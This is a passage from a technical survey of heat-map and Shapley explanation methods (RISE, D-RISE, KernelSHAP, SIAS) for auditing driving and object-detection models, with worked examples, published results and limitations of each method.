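The pedestrian now scores 1 − 0 = 1 and the road 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. This debiased RISE needs no extra runs of the model, since it only replaces the factor $M_i(\lambda)/p$ in the sum with $(M_i(\lambda)-p)/(p(1-p))$. Its scores also have a meaningful sign, so a green light that counts against braking gets a negative score. On an ordinary RISE map, the light would only look a little colder than the road.

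Hatakeyama and colleagues prove that a pixel scores zero if switching it on or off never changes the output. They then treat a score near zero as a sign that the pixel has almost no effect, but the proof does not support this inference. A pixel that raises the output under some masks and lowers it equally under others also scores zero. Their evidence for the correction consists of example photographs in which the background scores moved close to zero.

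### Small objects, weak effects and mixed sizes

The correction works only for regions that the masks can hide separately. On a 1600 by 900 pixel frame, the original 7 by 7 grid has cells of about 228 by 128 pixels, and the distant pedestrian fills 1.5% of one cell. Even a 16 by 16 grid has cells of 100 by 56 pixels, which are still much larger than the pedestrian.

Suppose a parked van stands 40 pixels to the side of the pedestrian, on the 16 by 16 grid. Because of the random shift, a cell boundary falls between them in 40% of the masks, and only in those masks can one be visible without the other. Ignoring soft edges, the part of the van at that distance scores 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Debiased RISE lowers this to 0.6, still more than half the pedestrian's score, although the model does not use the van. Without the random shift, two objects inside one cell would have the same score.

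Sampling noise is a separate problem. With half the cells visible, a debiased score compares two averages, each over about $N/2$ masks, and its typical error is roughly

$$\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the output from mask to mask. If $\sigma$ is 0.25, then 4,000 masks leave an error of about 0.008. An object that changes the braking score by 0.2 would stand out clearly, but one that changes it by 0.01 would not. Halving the effect means that the auditor needs four times as many masks for the same relative precision.

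Each object tends to have a smaller effect in a crowded scene. At the junction with two red lights, for example, the pedestrian decides the outcome only in the quarter of masks that hide both lights. The other objects still appear and disappear from mask to mask, which keeps $\sigma$ high. This noise can also create false hot spots. Among 256 cells with no influence, the highest score would typically lie almost three standard errors above zero, at about 0.02 in this example, which is enough to outrank a real but weak cause.

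An easy way to check for noise is to compute two maps from separate sets of masks and compare them. *GeoXplain* (2026), which applies RISE to weather models, found that the correlation between such maps rose from about 0.06 with 32 masks to 0.68 with 1,024. *GeoXplain* describes its tests as preliminary because they cover only nine cases. High agreement would not rule out the other errors, since both maps would have the same offset and coarse cells.

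Objects of different sizes need different masks. A near truck of 400 by 225 pixels covers about 16 cells of the 16 by 16 grid. The chance that a mask hides all 16 is 1 in 65,536, so 4,000 masks will almost certainly never hide the whole truck. If the model can recognise the truck from whatever part remains visible, the truck will score hardly higher than the road. A 4 by 4 grid would hide the truck far more often, but a distant cyclist would then share a cell of 400 by 225 pixels with everything nearby.

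Petsiuk and colleagues report that RISE maps are sometimes noisy, especially when objects vary in size. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (Andres, Martinez-Seras and colleagues, 2024) describes a related failure with a sliding square of fixed size. Squares of 32 or 64 pixels produced useful maps for a small robot gripper but not for the much larger people in the same pictures.

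Smaller cells give a sharper map but require more masks, because each cell hides less of any object. If halving the width and height of the cells divides an object's effect equally among four cells, each has a quarter of the effect, and the same relative precision takes 16 times as many masks, or 64,000 instead of 4,000. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends that researchers always report the number and size of their masks. Without those figures, a reader cannot tell whether a low-scoring region had little influence or the masks failed to detect its influence.

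### D-RISE and the match score

A detector has no fixed output for "the third pedestrian from the left". It produces a list of candidate boxes, and the list changes with every mask. D-RISE, which *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* introduced, therefore measures how well the boxes in each masked image match the detection it has to explain. For a target $t$ and a candidate $j$, the match score is

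$$s(t,j) = \mathrm{IoU}(B_t,B_j)\times\cos(P_t,P_j)\times O_j$$

- $\mathrm{IoU}$ (intersection over union) is the area where the two boxes overlap, divided by the total area they cover.
- $\cos(P_t,P_j)$ measures how similar their class probabilities are.
- $O_j$ is the candidate's objectness, the detector's estimate that the box contains any object at all. D-RISE omits this factor for detectors that do not compute it.

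Because the three are multiplied, a candidate must do well on all of them to get a high match score. D-RISE weights each mask by the highest match score among all candidates, then sums the weighted masks as RISE does. The same set of runs can be used for every object in the image. With 5,000 masks on a 16 by 16 grid, D-RISE took about 70 seconds per image for the detector YOLOv3 and 170 seconds for Faster R-CNN. A 30 by 30 grid gave finer maps with more speckle.

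D-RISE can also map an object that the detector missed. In one photograph, YOLOv3 had missed a backpack. The D-RISE map for the missing box highlighted the straps, which suggests that the detector had responded to them but lost the object at a later step. An auditor could make the same kind of map for a pedestrian whom a car failed to detect.

In crowds, the highest match can come from a neighbour's detection instead of the target's. Suppose two pedestrians have boxes 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, one shifted 20 pixels sideways from the other, so their IoU is one third. Both detections have an objectness of 0.9 and the same class probabilities, and the masks hide each person independently half the time.

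| What the mask shows | Best match for the target |
|---|---|
| The target, with or without the neighbour | 0.9 |
| Only the neighbour | 0.3 |
| Neither | 0 |

After debiasing, the target scores 0.75 and the neighbour 0.15, even if the detector never uses the neighbour to find the target. The neighbour gets this score only because its own box partly matches the target's box when the target is not detected. If the boxes did not overlap, the IoU would be zero and the jump could not happen, so the error occurs only in scenes where people or cars are close together.

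The class term prevents a jump from a cyclist to the bicycle if the detector outputs all its class probabilities. Andres and colleagues had to drop this term for YOLOv8 because its standard software returns only the most likely class. In their version, any confident box that overlaps the target can take the target's place.

### Tests of D-RISE

The D-RISE paper compared the method with Grad-CAM on COCO, using YOLOv3. The hottest point of the map fell inside the target's outline in 84.6% of cases for D-RISE and 42.1% for Grad-CAM. D-RISE also scored better when pixels were removed in the order the map ranked them (0.044 against 0.076, where lower is better). Grad-CAM was a weak baseline here because it explained only the class score. In a separate check, replacing the detector's weights with random ones made the D-RISE maps unintelligible, as expected if the maps depend on what the detector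 has learned.

A test with a planted bias gives better evidence of faithfulness. The researchers trained YOLOv3 on images in which they had put a coloured dot at one upper corner of the box around every fire hydrant and stop sign. On normal images, its accuracy for these two classes fell by about 11% and 13%, but other classes were unaffected. The researchers then moved the dot around in test images. When the dot caused a false hydrant detection in the background, the D-RISE map highlighted the dot. The average map for hydrants also had a hot spot at the corner where the dot had been during training.

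D-RISE can reveal a real bias in the model, but the paper shows individual examples and does not count how often the maps highlighted the dot. A bright dot away from other objects is also easy to isolate with a mask, so the test does not show whether D-RISE would find a bias involving one of several overlapping cars.

Tests that delete pixels also need to be adjusted for crowds. Andres and colleagues give an example with two people, where pixels are deleted using a map for one of them. The ordinary score tracks the detector's confidence that there is a person anywhere in the image. Because the other person is still visible, the score stays high after the target has largely disappeared, which makes a good map look bad. Their alternative, D-Deletion, counts only boxes of the right class whose IoU with the target exceeds a set threshold.

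Andres and colleagues used it on pictures of a battery assembly table with several identical batteries. For the individual batteries, D-Deletion was 0.436 for RISE and 0.031 for D-RISE (lower is better), and the hottest point fell inside the target's box in 1.4% of cases for RISE and 100% for D-RISE. The ordinary deletion score showed a much smaller difference, 0.766 against 0.621. RISE and D-RISE were much closer in a second set of pictures, with at most one object of each class. The battery set has only seven images, but the gap clearly arose because RISE produced one map for all the batteries together.

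### Masks that follow the image

D-MFPP, also from Andres and colleagues, keeps the match score but replaces the random grid with superpixels, which are groups of neighbouring pixels of similar colour that the method switches on or off together. It divides the image at several scales, so some masks hide large pieces and others small ones, which directly addresses the problem of the truck and the cyclist. Its weakness is that a superpixel may join relevant and irrelevant pixels, such as those of a dark coat and the dark van behind it.

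Andres and Del Ser (2025) combine random and superpixel masks in *D-CRISP*. They compare the methods using YOLOv8 on the 5,000 COCO validation images. In the table, D-CRISP uses 25% random masks and 75% superpixel masks.

| Method | D-Deletion, 5,000 masks | D-Deletion, 500 masks | Hottest point in box, 5,000 masks | Hottest point in box, 500 masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-RISE | 0.228 | 0.255 | 91.1% | 73.6% |
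| D-MFPP | 0.118 | 0.137 | 98.4% | 96.8% |
| D-CRISP | 0.119 | 0.139 | 97.4% | 91.5% |

With 500 masks, both newer methods scored better on D-Deletion than D-RISE did with 5,000. The share of D-RISE's heat inside the target's box was 13.2% with either number of masks, even though the hottest point fell outside the box far more often with 500. The offset probably explains the constant share, because most of the heat on an undebiased map lies on the background however many masks are used.

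The gap between the methods narrows when every class counts equally, with D-RISE at 0.101, D-MFPP at 0.075 and D-CRISP at 0.071. D-RISE's disadvantage therefore seems to lie mostly in the common classes. People make up about 30% of the detections and cars are the next most frequent, so this counts against using D-RISE in road scenes.

For small objects, D-CRISP scored 0.077 on D-Deletion, against 0.078 for D-MFPP and 0.175 for D-RISE. But "small" here includes anything up to 66,636 square pixels, the area of a square with sides of about 258 pixels. The distant pedestrian covers only 432 square pixels, so these averages are weak evidence of how the methods perform on objects that size.

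Superpixels did not always help. In one photograph, the detector found a person reflected in a mirror. The superpixel methods tended to highlight the whole mirror, although the person took up less than about 30% of it, while D-RISE highlighted mainly the person's head. Reflections in shop windows and car bodies could cause similar problems in street scenes.

The newer methods also need more preparation. Andres and Del Ser took about 78 seconds to generate 5,000 random masks, but they could reuse them for every image, whereas superpixel masks have to be rebuilt each time. D-CRISP avoids only part of this work, because three quarters of the masks in its most accurate setting are still specific to the image.

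### Reusing a map in later frames

D-RISE takes a minute or more per image, which is too slow to follow a moving car. *Real-Time Incremental Explanations for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Calderón-Peña, Chockler and Kelly, 2024) proposes INCX, which runs D-RISE only on the first frame of a video. In later frames, a tracker finds the same object, and INCX moves and scales the old map to fit the new box. It then searches for a small set of the highest-scoring pixels that is enough for the detector to find the object with everything else blacked out.

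Calderón-Peña and colleagues tested INCX with three detectors on four driving datasets, including nuScenes. The reported time fell from 170.55 to 1.06 seconds in the best case and from 225.65 to 38.84 seconds in the worst. They describe the gain as two orders of magnitude in most cases, but by their own figures, INCX was more than 100 times faster in only one of the 12 combinations of detector and dataset, and about 6 to 60 times faster in the others.

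The moved maps resembled fresh D-RISE maps, with average correlations between 0.82 and 0.96. The comparison was not very demanding, because the fresh maps came from only 1,000 masks on a 4 by 4 grid, and two blurred patches in about the same place correlate well. The sets of sufficient pixels agreed less closely, with average overlaps between 0.33 and 0.71, measured the same way as box overlap.

INCX assumes that the object is rigid, doesn't rotate, stays in the frame and isn't blocked from view. But a pedestrian's legs move, cars turn at junctions, and objects in dense traffic constantly hide one another. INCX also assumes that the detector relies on the same parts of the object from frame to frame. If a van hides a pedestrian up to the shoulders, the detector may switch from relying on the legs to relying on the head, while the moved map still highlights the legs. The search for sufficient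 pixels runs the detector again, so it can confirm that a set of pixels is enough for a detection, but it may include many unnecessary pixels because it still follows the order of the old map.

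## SHAP: sharing credit among regions of an image

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides a model's output among the regions of an image. Lundberg and Lee introduced it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) as a common framework for six earlier attribution methods. Its general version, KernelSHAP, works with any model. Like RISE, it runs the model on partly hidden copies of the image, but it combines the outputs into Shapley values.

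### The Shapley value

Let $N$ be the set of $n$ regions in the image, and let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the regions in $S$ are visible and a fill covers the rest. The Shapley value of region $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

The bracket is the change in the output when region $i$ joins the group $S$. The fraction is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The sum is therefore the average change in the output when we uncover region $i$, taken over every possible order of uncovering the regions one at a time.

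The Shapley value is the only rule with all four of these properties:

- The shares add up to the difference between the output for the full image and the output for an image that is all fill (efficiency).
- Two regions that make the same difference to every group get the same share (symmetry).
- A region that never makes a difference gets zero (dummy).
- If the output is the sum of two other outputs, each region's share is the sum of its shares in the two (additivity).

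*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) argues that additivity is harder to justify than the other Shapley axioms. Additivity suits a model that adds up its inputs, but most models don't do that. If a model multiplies independent inputs that average zero, for example, every input gets an equal share of the credit, however large its value.

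Lundberg and Lee claimed that SHAP's uniqueness follows from a shorter list of properties that omits symmetry. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) give a counterexample in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. A method that always uncovers the inputs in one fixed order has the listed properties but produces different scores from SHAP. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves uniqueness after adding back a restricted form of symmetry.

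The theorem determines a unique way to divide the output once we know $v(S)$ for every group, but this uniqueness matters less in practice than it may seem because an engineer still has to choose the regions, the fill and the output. Sundararajan and Najmi show that published methods that all use the Shapley value make these choices differently and get very different scores.

### KernelSHAP and its cost

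For images, the players are usually superpixels. KernelSHAP estimates their Shapley values by fitting a simple linear model to the outputs:

1. Divide the image into $M$ superpixels and choose a fill. LIME, the earlier method on which KernelSHAP builds, replaces a hidden superpixel with the average of neighbouring pixels.
2. Choose many groups of superpixels. For each group, show only its members and run the model.
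3. Write each group as a list $z$ of ones (visible) and zeros (hidden), and fit $g(z)=\phi_0+\sum_i\phi_i z_i$ to the outputs by weighted least squares. A group with $|z|$ visible superpixels gets the weight

$$\pi(z)=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z|}\,|z|\,(M-|z|)}$$

4. Use the fitted coefficients $\phi_i$ as the scores.

The weight is infinite for the full image and the all-fill image, which forces the scores to sum to the difference between the model's outputs on those two images. Lundberg and Lee prove that the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values when every possible group is included, but they are only estimates when the groups are sampled.

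The weights are largest for very small and very large groups. With 49 superpixels, the 98 groups that show or hide exactly one superpixel carry about 23% of the finite weight. The 49 images with one superpixel hidden show directly how hiding each region affects the output, but the fit combines their results with those of all the other groups.

Forty-nine superpixels, as many as the cells in RISE's original grid, can form $2^{49}$ groups, or about 563 trillion. Trying them all at 1,000 runs per second would take almost 18,000 years. A frame of 1600 by 900 pixels divided into squares of 32 pixels has about 1,400 regions, and each additional region doubles the number of groups. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that exact computation is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm is fast in every case.

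Sampling makes the task feasible, but it still takes many runs of the model. Suppose a region adds 1 to the output in half of all orders and 0 in the other half. To estimate its share to within a typical error of 0.01, we need about 2,500 random orders. This takes about 120,000 runs with 49 superpixels and about 3.5 million with 1,400 regions. Lundberg and Lee found that KernelSHAP needs fewer runs than sampling orders for similar accuracy, but they tested this on small decision trees. To explain images of handwritten digits, they used 50,000 samples.

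### Gradient-based variants

Deep SHAP reduces the computation by using the network's internal structure. It computes Shapley values for small components, such as a single activation function, and passes them backwards through the layers. Lundberg and Lee describe the result as an approximation, since the method treats the inputs as independent and the network as linear.

The shares can then depend on how the network arranges a calculation. In an example from Sundararajan and Najmi, a network multiplies three inputs that all equal 1, with zero standing for absence. The Shapley value gives each input 1/3. If the network multiplies the first two inputs before bringing in the third, Deep SHAP gives them 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If it starts with the last two, the first input gets 1/2 instead. Two driving models that always produce the same output could therefore have different Deep SHAP maps.

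Integrated Gradients changes all pixels together along a straight line from a starting image to the real one and adds up the gradients on the way. Gradient SHAP averages the results over several starting images. Sundararajan and Najmi explain that if we split every pixel's change into many tiny steps and treat each step as a player, the Shapley shares approach those of Integrated Gradients for a smooth function. If the starting image is black, the intermediate images are darker versions of the scene, whereas KernelSHAP with a black fill produces patchworks of black and real regions. The darker images look less artificial, but none of them shows the junction with just one object missing.

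### Two red lights

Suppose a model at the junction outputs 1 (brake) if it detects either of two red lights, and 0 otherwise. The left light raises the output from 0 to 1 when it is added before the right light, which happens in half of all orders, and changes nothing when it is added second. Its Shapley value is therefore 1/2, and so is that of the right light.

Now suppose another model brakes only if both lights are visible, perhaps because it learned that a single red light may apply to another lane. The left light changes the decision only when it is added second, which again happens in half of all orders, so its Shapley value is still 1/2.

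| | Either light suffices | Both lights are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of each light | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| RISE: average output with the light visible | 1 | 1/2 |
| RISE: average output with the light hidden | 1/2 | 0 |
| RISE: difference between the two | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Drop in output when one light is removed | 0 | 1 |
| Drop in output when both are removed | 1 | 1 |

The audit question has opposite answers for the two models, yet Shapley values and debiased RISE give them identical scores, so these scores don't show whether a cue is redundant or necessary. Ordinary RISE does give the cues different scores, 1 in one model and 1/2 in the other, but the background scores also differ, at 3/4 and 1/4. Rescaling each map to the range 0 to 1 for display removes the difference between the models.

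For RISE, the tie depends on hiding exactly half of the cells. If each light is visible with probability $p$, the debiased score is $1-p$ when either light suffices and $p$ when both are needed. With 90% of the cells visible, the scores are 0.1 and 0.9, much closer to the result of removing one light, but the auditor would need more masks because each one hides less. The Shapley value has no such setting. Kumar and colleagues point out that the effect of changing one input alone is only one of many terms in its average. With 49 regions, removing one region from the full image has a weight of 1/49.

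A Shapley value can even have the opposite sign to the removal effect. In a user study, Lundberg and Lee described a sickness score that is 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. For a patient with both symptoms, each has a Shapley value of +1, although removing either one would raise the score by 3. SHAP matched the participants' answers much better than the other methods. But participants had been asked to assign credit among the symptoms, so the study shows that SHAP matches how people share credit, not that its scores predict the effect of removing something.

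Kumar and colleagues question whether causes like these should share credit. They describe a beetle that grows long wings at a certain temperature if it has either of two mutations. According to research they cite, people prefer to name the temperature as the cause, since neither mutation is necessary if the beetle has both. The Shapley values would be 2/3 for the temperature and 1/6 for each mutation. These values rank the temperature first, but they don't show that it is necessary and the mutations are not.

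Two papers on logical explanations take the criticism further. They call a feature relevant if it appears in a rule that guarantees the output but would not if any condition were dropped. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that a relevant feature can have a Shapley value of zero while an irrelevant one has a nonzero value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of variables, there are yes-or-no functions in which irrelevant features outrank relevant ones. Both results concern exact Shapley values, so more sampling would not fix the problem. But they show only that such functions exist, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves open how common they are.

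### Interaction indices

An interaction index measures whether two regions do more together than separately. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* describes it as a generalisation of the Shapley value. For regions $i$ and $j$, the standard version averages

$$v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S)$$

over the groups $S$ of other regions, with weights like those of the Shapley value. If either light suffices, this is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. If both are needed, it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1. A negative index therefore suggests that two cues can replace each other, and a positive one that they depend on each other. With only two regions, adding half the index to a light's Shapley value gives exactly the drop from removing it, which is 0 in one case and 1 in the other.

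With more than two objects, pairwise indices are not enough. If the pedestrian or either red light suffices, each pair has an index of −1/2, which still indicates redundancy, but we need a three-way term to recover the removal effect. If the model needs any two of the three, every pair has an index of zero, because the pair's effect is +1 when the third object is hidden and −1 when it is visible, and these cancel. The number of pairs also grows quickly, from 1,176 for 49 regions to almost a million for 1,400. An auditor with a short list of suspected objects can more simply remove each object and then each pair.

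The result also depends on the scale of the output. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) compared explanations of a model's probability, its log-odds (the logarithm of the probability divided by its complement) and its yes-or-no decision. The most important feature sometimes differed between explanations, and so did the sign of a feature's contribution. Suppose the log-odds of braking are −2 with no red light visible and rise by 4 for each red light. The lights' effects add up on this scale, so their interaction is zero. As probabilities, the outputs are 0.12 with no light, 0.88 with one and 0.998 with two, which gives an interaction of about −0.65, so an auditor would call the lights redundant only on the probability scale.

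### Superpixels that cross object borders

Like the superpixel masks of D-MFPP, SHAP's superpixels can join parts of two objects. Suppose one superpixel contains a pedestrian's head and chest, while another contains the legs and part of a dark van behind them. If the model detects the pedestrian only when the whole body is visible, each superpixel has a Shapley value of 1/2. If the van makes up 90% of the second superpixel, adding up the pixel scores within each outline gives the van 0.45 of the credit, even when the Shapley values are exact and the van doesn't affect the model's output.

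Smaller superpixels cross fewer borders, but they divide large objects into more players. Suppose a model brakes if it recognises either a pedestrian or the lead car. With one region for each, both get 1/2. Now the algorithm divides the car into four superpixels:

| What the model needs to recognise the car | Pedestrian's share | Car's total share |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of its four superpixels | 1/5 | 4/5 |
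| All four of its superpixels | 4/5 | 1/5 |

The photograph stays the same, and removing either object still changes nothing. The car's share of the credit depends on how the algorithm divided the car and on how well the model recognises parts of cars. Kumar and colleagues prove a similar result for data in tables, where adding an exact copy of one feature can change the other features' scores even though the predictions stay the same.

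One remedy is to make each object a single player. PixelSHAP, the method behind Goldshmidt's traffic maps, does this using the outlines of detected objects. This avoids dividing the car into parts, but two redundant lights would still get 1/2 of the credit each.

### What counts as absent

All these calculations assume we know the model's output when a region is absent. But a camera model needs a value for every pixel, so an absent region must still be filled with something. *Explaining by Removing* describes 26 explanation methods by three choices: how they remove features, which output they study and how they summarise the results. Using the Shapley value settles only how SHAP summarises the results.

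Lundberg and Lee simulate a feature's absence by averaging the model's output over the values that feature could plausibly take given the visible features. For images, this means filling the hidden region with content that fits the rest of the scene. This is hard to compute, so KernelSHAP by default draws the hidden values from other examples and ignores what is visible. Using a single grey or average-coloured fill simplifies the computation further, which Lundberg and Lee justify by also assuming that the model is linear.

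The choice of fill changes which regions get credit. Suppose the two lights at a junction always show the same colour and are red half the time, and that the model uses only the left one. Both lights are red in the frame.

| Visible lights | Average output, independent fills | Average output, plausible fills |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Left only | 1 | 1 |
| Right only | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

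With independent fills, the left light gets 1/2 and the right light gets 0. With plausible fills, each gets 1/4, even though the model doesn't use the right light. The right light gets credit because when it is visible and red, any plausible fill on the left is also red.

Sundararajan and Najmi consider this a serious fault. They trained a linear model to predict the progress of diabetes, and it used only three of ten variables, but the plausible-fill method gave nonzero scores to the other seven. They also show that if every feature value of an example is unique in the training data, and the method uses only exact matches, all features get equal scores. This problem is especially likely with image regions, because two photographs rarely contain an identical patch. An engineer who uses plausible fills on road scenes therefore needs another model to generate them, and that model's errors affect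 the scores.

Supporters of plausible fills think it is useful to give the right light credit. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Adler and others on features that carry the same information as another feature. A lending model that isn't given an applicant's race may still discriminate through a related variable, and a method that credits related features can help reveal this. In the traffic example, the score would correctly indicate that the right light predicts the model's output.

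Defenders of independent fills reply that an explanation of a model should not give credit to an input the model does not use. Kumar and colleagues attribute this view to Merrick and Taly, and *Explaining by Removing* cites Janzing and colleagues for further arguments on the same side. But independent fills create impossible scenes, such as a junction with one red and one green light for the same lane. Such scenes may be absent from the training data, so the model's output on them may reveal little about how it normally drives. Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment that exploited this weakness. Slack and others built models that discriminated on real data but behaved differently on KernelSHAP's artificial examples, so the explanations made them look fair.

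Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22 and conclude that Shapley values are unsuitable as a general measure of importance. Sundararajan and Najmi are less pessimistic. They propose comparing the input with one explicitly chosen baseline. This method never gives credit to an unused input, but they acknowledge that for images it produces unrealistic mixtures of pixels. Terminology also varies between papers. Kumar and colleagues call independent fills "interventional", while *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses that word only for fills that follow the causal structure of the data.

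Independent fills come closer to answering the audit question, because removing the right light would not affect a model that reads only the left one. But neither kind of fill represents an absent object. A fill copied from another frame may contain a car, and a plausible fill for a missing traffic light may well be another traffic light.

### Shapley methods built for driving

In *Understanding Decision-Making of Autonomous Driving via Semantic Attribution*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) try to connect heat maps with named things in the scene. Their driving model takes one image and chooses whether to go forward, brake, turn left or turn right. They object that a heat map shows where the important pixels are but not what those pixels represent, for example when a traffic light overlaps a building. They also argue that the straight path of Integrated Gradients gives credit to irrelevant regions.

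To address the naming problem, Shi and colleagues trained BlobGAN, an image generator that represents a scene as a set of ellipses, or "blobs". Each blob has a position, a size, a shape and a list of numbers that describes its appearance. They worked out what each blob represents by changing it and checking which labelled objects changed, and added words such as "front" and "left" by hand. The gradients run from the driving decision through the generated image to the blobs, so credit can go to "front car" or "left curb" instead of to pixels.

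Their method, SIAS (Semantic-Informed Aumann-Shapley), follows a path that changes only some pixels at each step, in an order that depends on the gradients and the blobs. The order starts with pixels that have little influence and is meant to keep each object's region coherent.

In one example, the map suggested that the model decided to drive forward because of a green reflection on a building. Shi and colleagues then added red circles to the front view in the validation images, and 27.6% of the decisions were wrong. This is good evidence of a flaw in the model, because they changed the input and observed the decisions directly. It is weaker evidence for SIAS, because the circles would have caused the same errors whatever the map had shown.

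Their comparisons with other methods also measure agreement between methods more than faithfulness. One test counted a region as important if most of the attribution methods highlighted it. In a survey, 50 people judged how well each map located objects that another attribution method had picked out. Another test removed blobs near the hottest pixels and counted how often the decision changed, which is closer to the audit question.

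SIAS also drops the averaging over orders that makes Shapley values give equal players equal credit. If the path restores the left red light before the right one, the left light gets all the credit when either light alone would suffice, and the right light gets it all when both are needed. The blob scores explain the decision on an image made by the generator, so they apply to the camera frame only if the driving model treats the two images alike. Shi and colleagues say it is uncertain how well the generator, trained on one driving dataset, would work on other data.

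A related paper, *Traffic Scene-Informed Attribution of Autonomous Driving Decisions*, works at an inner layer instead of using the blobs. It guides the path with the product of gradients and feature maps, which HiResCAM also uses. The path starts from inner values that an optimiser has adjusted until the model's decision changes, rather than from a black image. This starting point is specific to the decision, but it may not correspond to a real scene with an object missing.

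On the same kind of four-action model, this method scored 0.822 on a test of how well the scores predict the change in output when features are removed, where 1 is perfect. A straight path scored 0.722 and Guided Grad-CAM 0.604. When features were removed in order of importance, SAMP, a competing method, did slightly better (0.125 against 0.136, where lower is better). This method takes about 29 seconds for one image, or about 0.9 seconds per image in batches of 32.

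The paper also explains a model that predicts lane changes from a table of the speeds and positions of surrounding vehicles. Each vehicle has its own entries, so no region can cross an object's border. In one example, the method assigned credit for a left lane change to the empty spaces on the left, which would be hard to show on a heat map because there is no object to highlight. Even with this simpler input, the method scored only 0.685 on the same prediction test.

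## How an object's position and size in the frame affect its score

An object's score can change just because the object moves to another part of the frame or covers more pixels. The change may come from the driving model, from how Grad-CAM or RISE computes the map, or from how the auditor combines the map's pixel values into a score.

### A blind spot for traffic lights

*Mind the Pad* (Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) investigates a detector that found a small but visible traffic light in one frame of a drive and missed it completely in the next. The main difference between the frames was a slight vertical shift as the car moved forward. The detector was an SSD, a convolutional network that predicts all its boxes in one pass, trained on road scenes from the BSTLD dataset.

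The failure was traced to padding. A 3 by 3 filter centred on the edge of a feature map needs values from beyond the edge, and most networks supply zeros. The values inside the map are usually not zero, even for an empty image, because each layer adds its own constants. The filter therefore responds to a boundary that isn't in the scene. In the early layers, this affected only a thin border, but later layers spread it inwards until the feature maps contained lines well inside the frame. These lines appeared in every scene.

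In a band near the top of the image, the lines raised the detector's score for "background" and lowered its score for "traffic light". A clearly visible light in this band scored only 7%. When Alsallakh and colleagues shifted the whole image up or down, the light's score was high again. They also made test images with a single light at different positions, and the score fell sharply exactly where the light entered the band. This is strong evidence of a fault in the model, because only the position changed.

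Symmetric padding, which fills the border with mirrored values instead of zeros, made the scores much more even across the frame. When the detector was retrained with this padding, its average precision (a standard measure of detection accuracy) rose from 49.58% to 57%, where a box counts as correct if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5. The right and bottom borders remained difficult because the image size caused some layers to use the padding on only one side.

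*Padding Aware Neurons* (Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres, 2023) reports that about 2% of the filters in three common image classifiers respond distinctively to padding. Changing the padding for only these filters in a ResNet-50 shifted the odds of most classes, by about 10% at most. Even among the 5,000 images whose outputs changed most, only 67 got a different label.

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues also warn that a row of zeros inside the image can trigger the same filters. The straight edge of a black mask might trigger them too, although they did not test masks.

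Removing the padding altogether is not a good solution. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021) found that removing it reduced accuracy most near the border, where networks had used it to determine their distance from the edge.

### Newer detectors and transformers

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Zone Evaluation*, tested a wider range of detectors by dividing COCO photographs into a small central rectangle and four rings around it. All the detectors did better in the centre than at the border. For DETR, which uses a transformer, average precision fell from 45.7 in the central rectangle to 29.8 in the outermost ring, and for YOLOv5 it fell from 46.7 to 36.0. The gap remained among objects of similar size.

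Detectors' poorer results near the border seem to come mainly from differences in how central and border objects look, not from their position. In a second experiment, Zheng and colleagues cut out 14,976 objects from another collection of photographs, scaled them to one size and placed them in a 3 by 3 grid on a black background. The detector did no better in the middle cell, and sometimes did worst there. Objects that came from the centre of a photograph were easier to detect wherever they were placed in the grid.

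This result doesn't contradict the blind spot in the traffic-light detector. Averaging over a third of the frame could easily hide a narrow band, and the two experiments used different networks.

Uneven training data can also make a detector depend on position. In *Towards Spatial Equilibrium Object Detection* (2023), a detector trained with unevenly sampled zones scored 13.1 points lower on the left of the image than on the right. *An Empirical Method to Quantify the Peripheral Performance Degradation in Deep Networks* (2020) found that objects in COCO, a general-purpose dataset, are most common just below the centre and rare along the border, especially in the upper corners. Driving data is probably uneven too, since traffic lights tend to be high in the frame and the road low.

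Transformers instead get position information from a positional encoding, which marks each patch's place or its distance from other patches. Engineers add it because the architecture has no built-in way to represent where a patch lies. In *What DINO saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) tested how much of this information remains in the final features of DINOv2, a widely used image encoder. They used microscope images with no natural top or bottom, so that cues such as the sky could not reveal a patch's position.

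A simple linear model could still predict position from the features with an $R^2$ of at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect prediction. Some channels were almost pure gradients across the frame. Pawlowsky and colleagues also found the bias in the newer DINOv3, but it was much weaker in several other encoders, including CLIP.

In *INSID3*, Cuttano, Trivigno and colleagues (2026) found that patches at the same position in two unrelated images often have similar DINOv3 features, mostly where the image has little content, such as a uniform background. To correct this, they ran an image of random noise through the encoder and found the main directions in which the resulting features varied. Noise has no objects, so they took these directions to represent position and removed them from the features of real images. This improved the matching of corresponding points between images by up to 6.6 percentage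 points.

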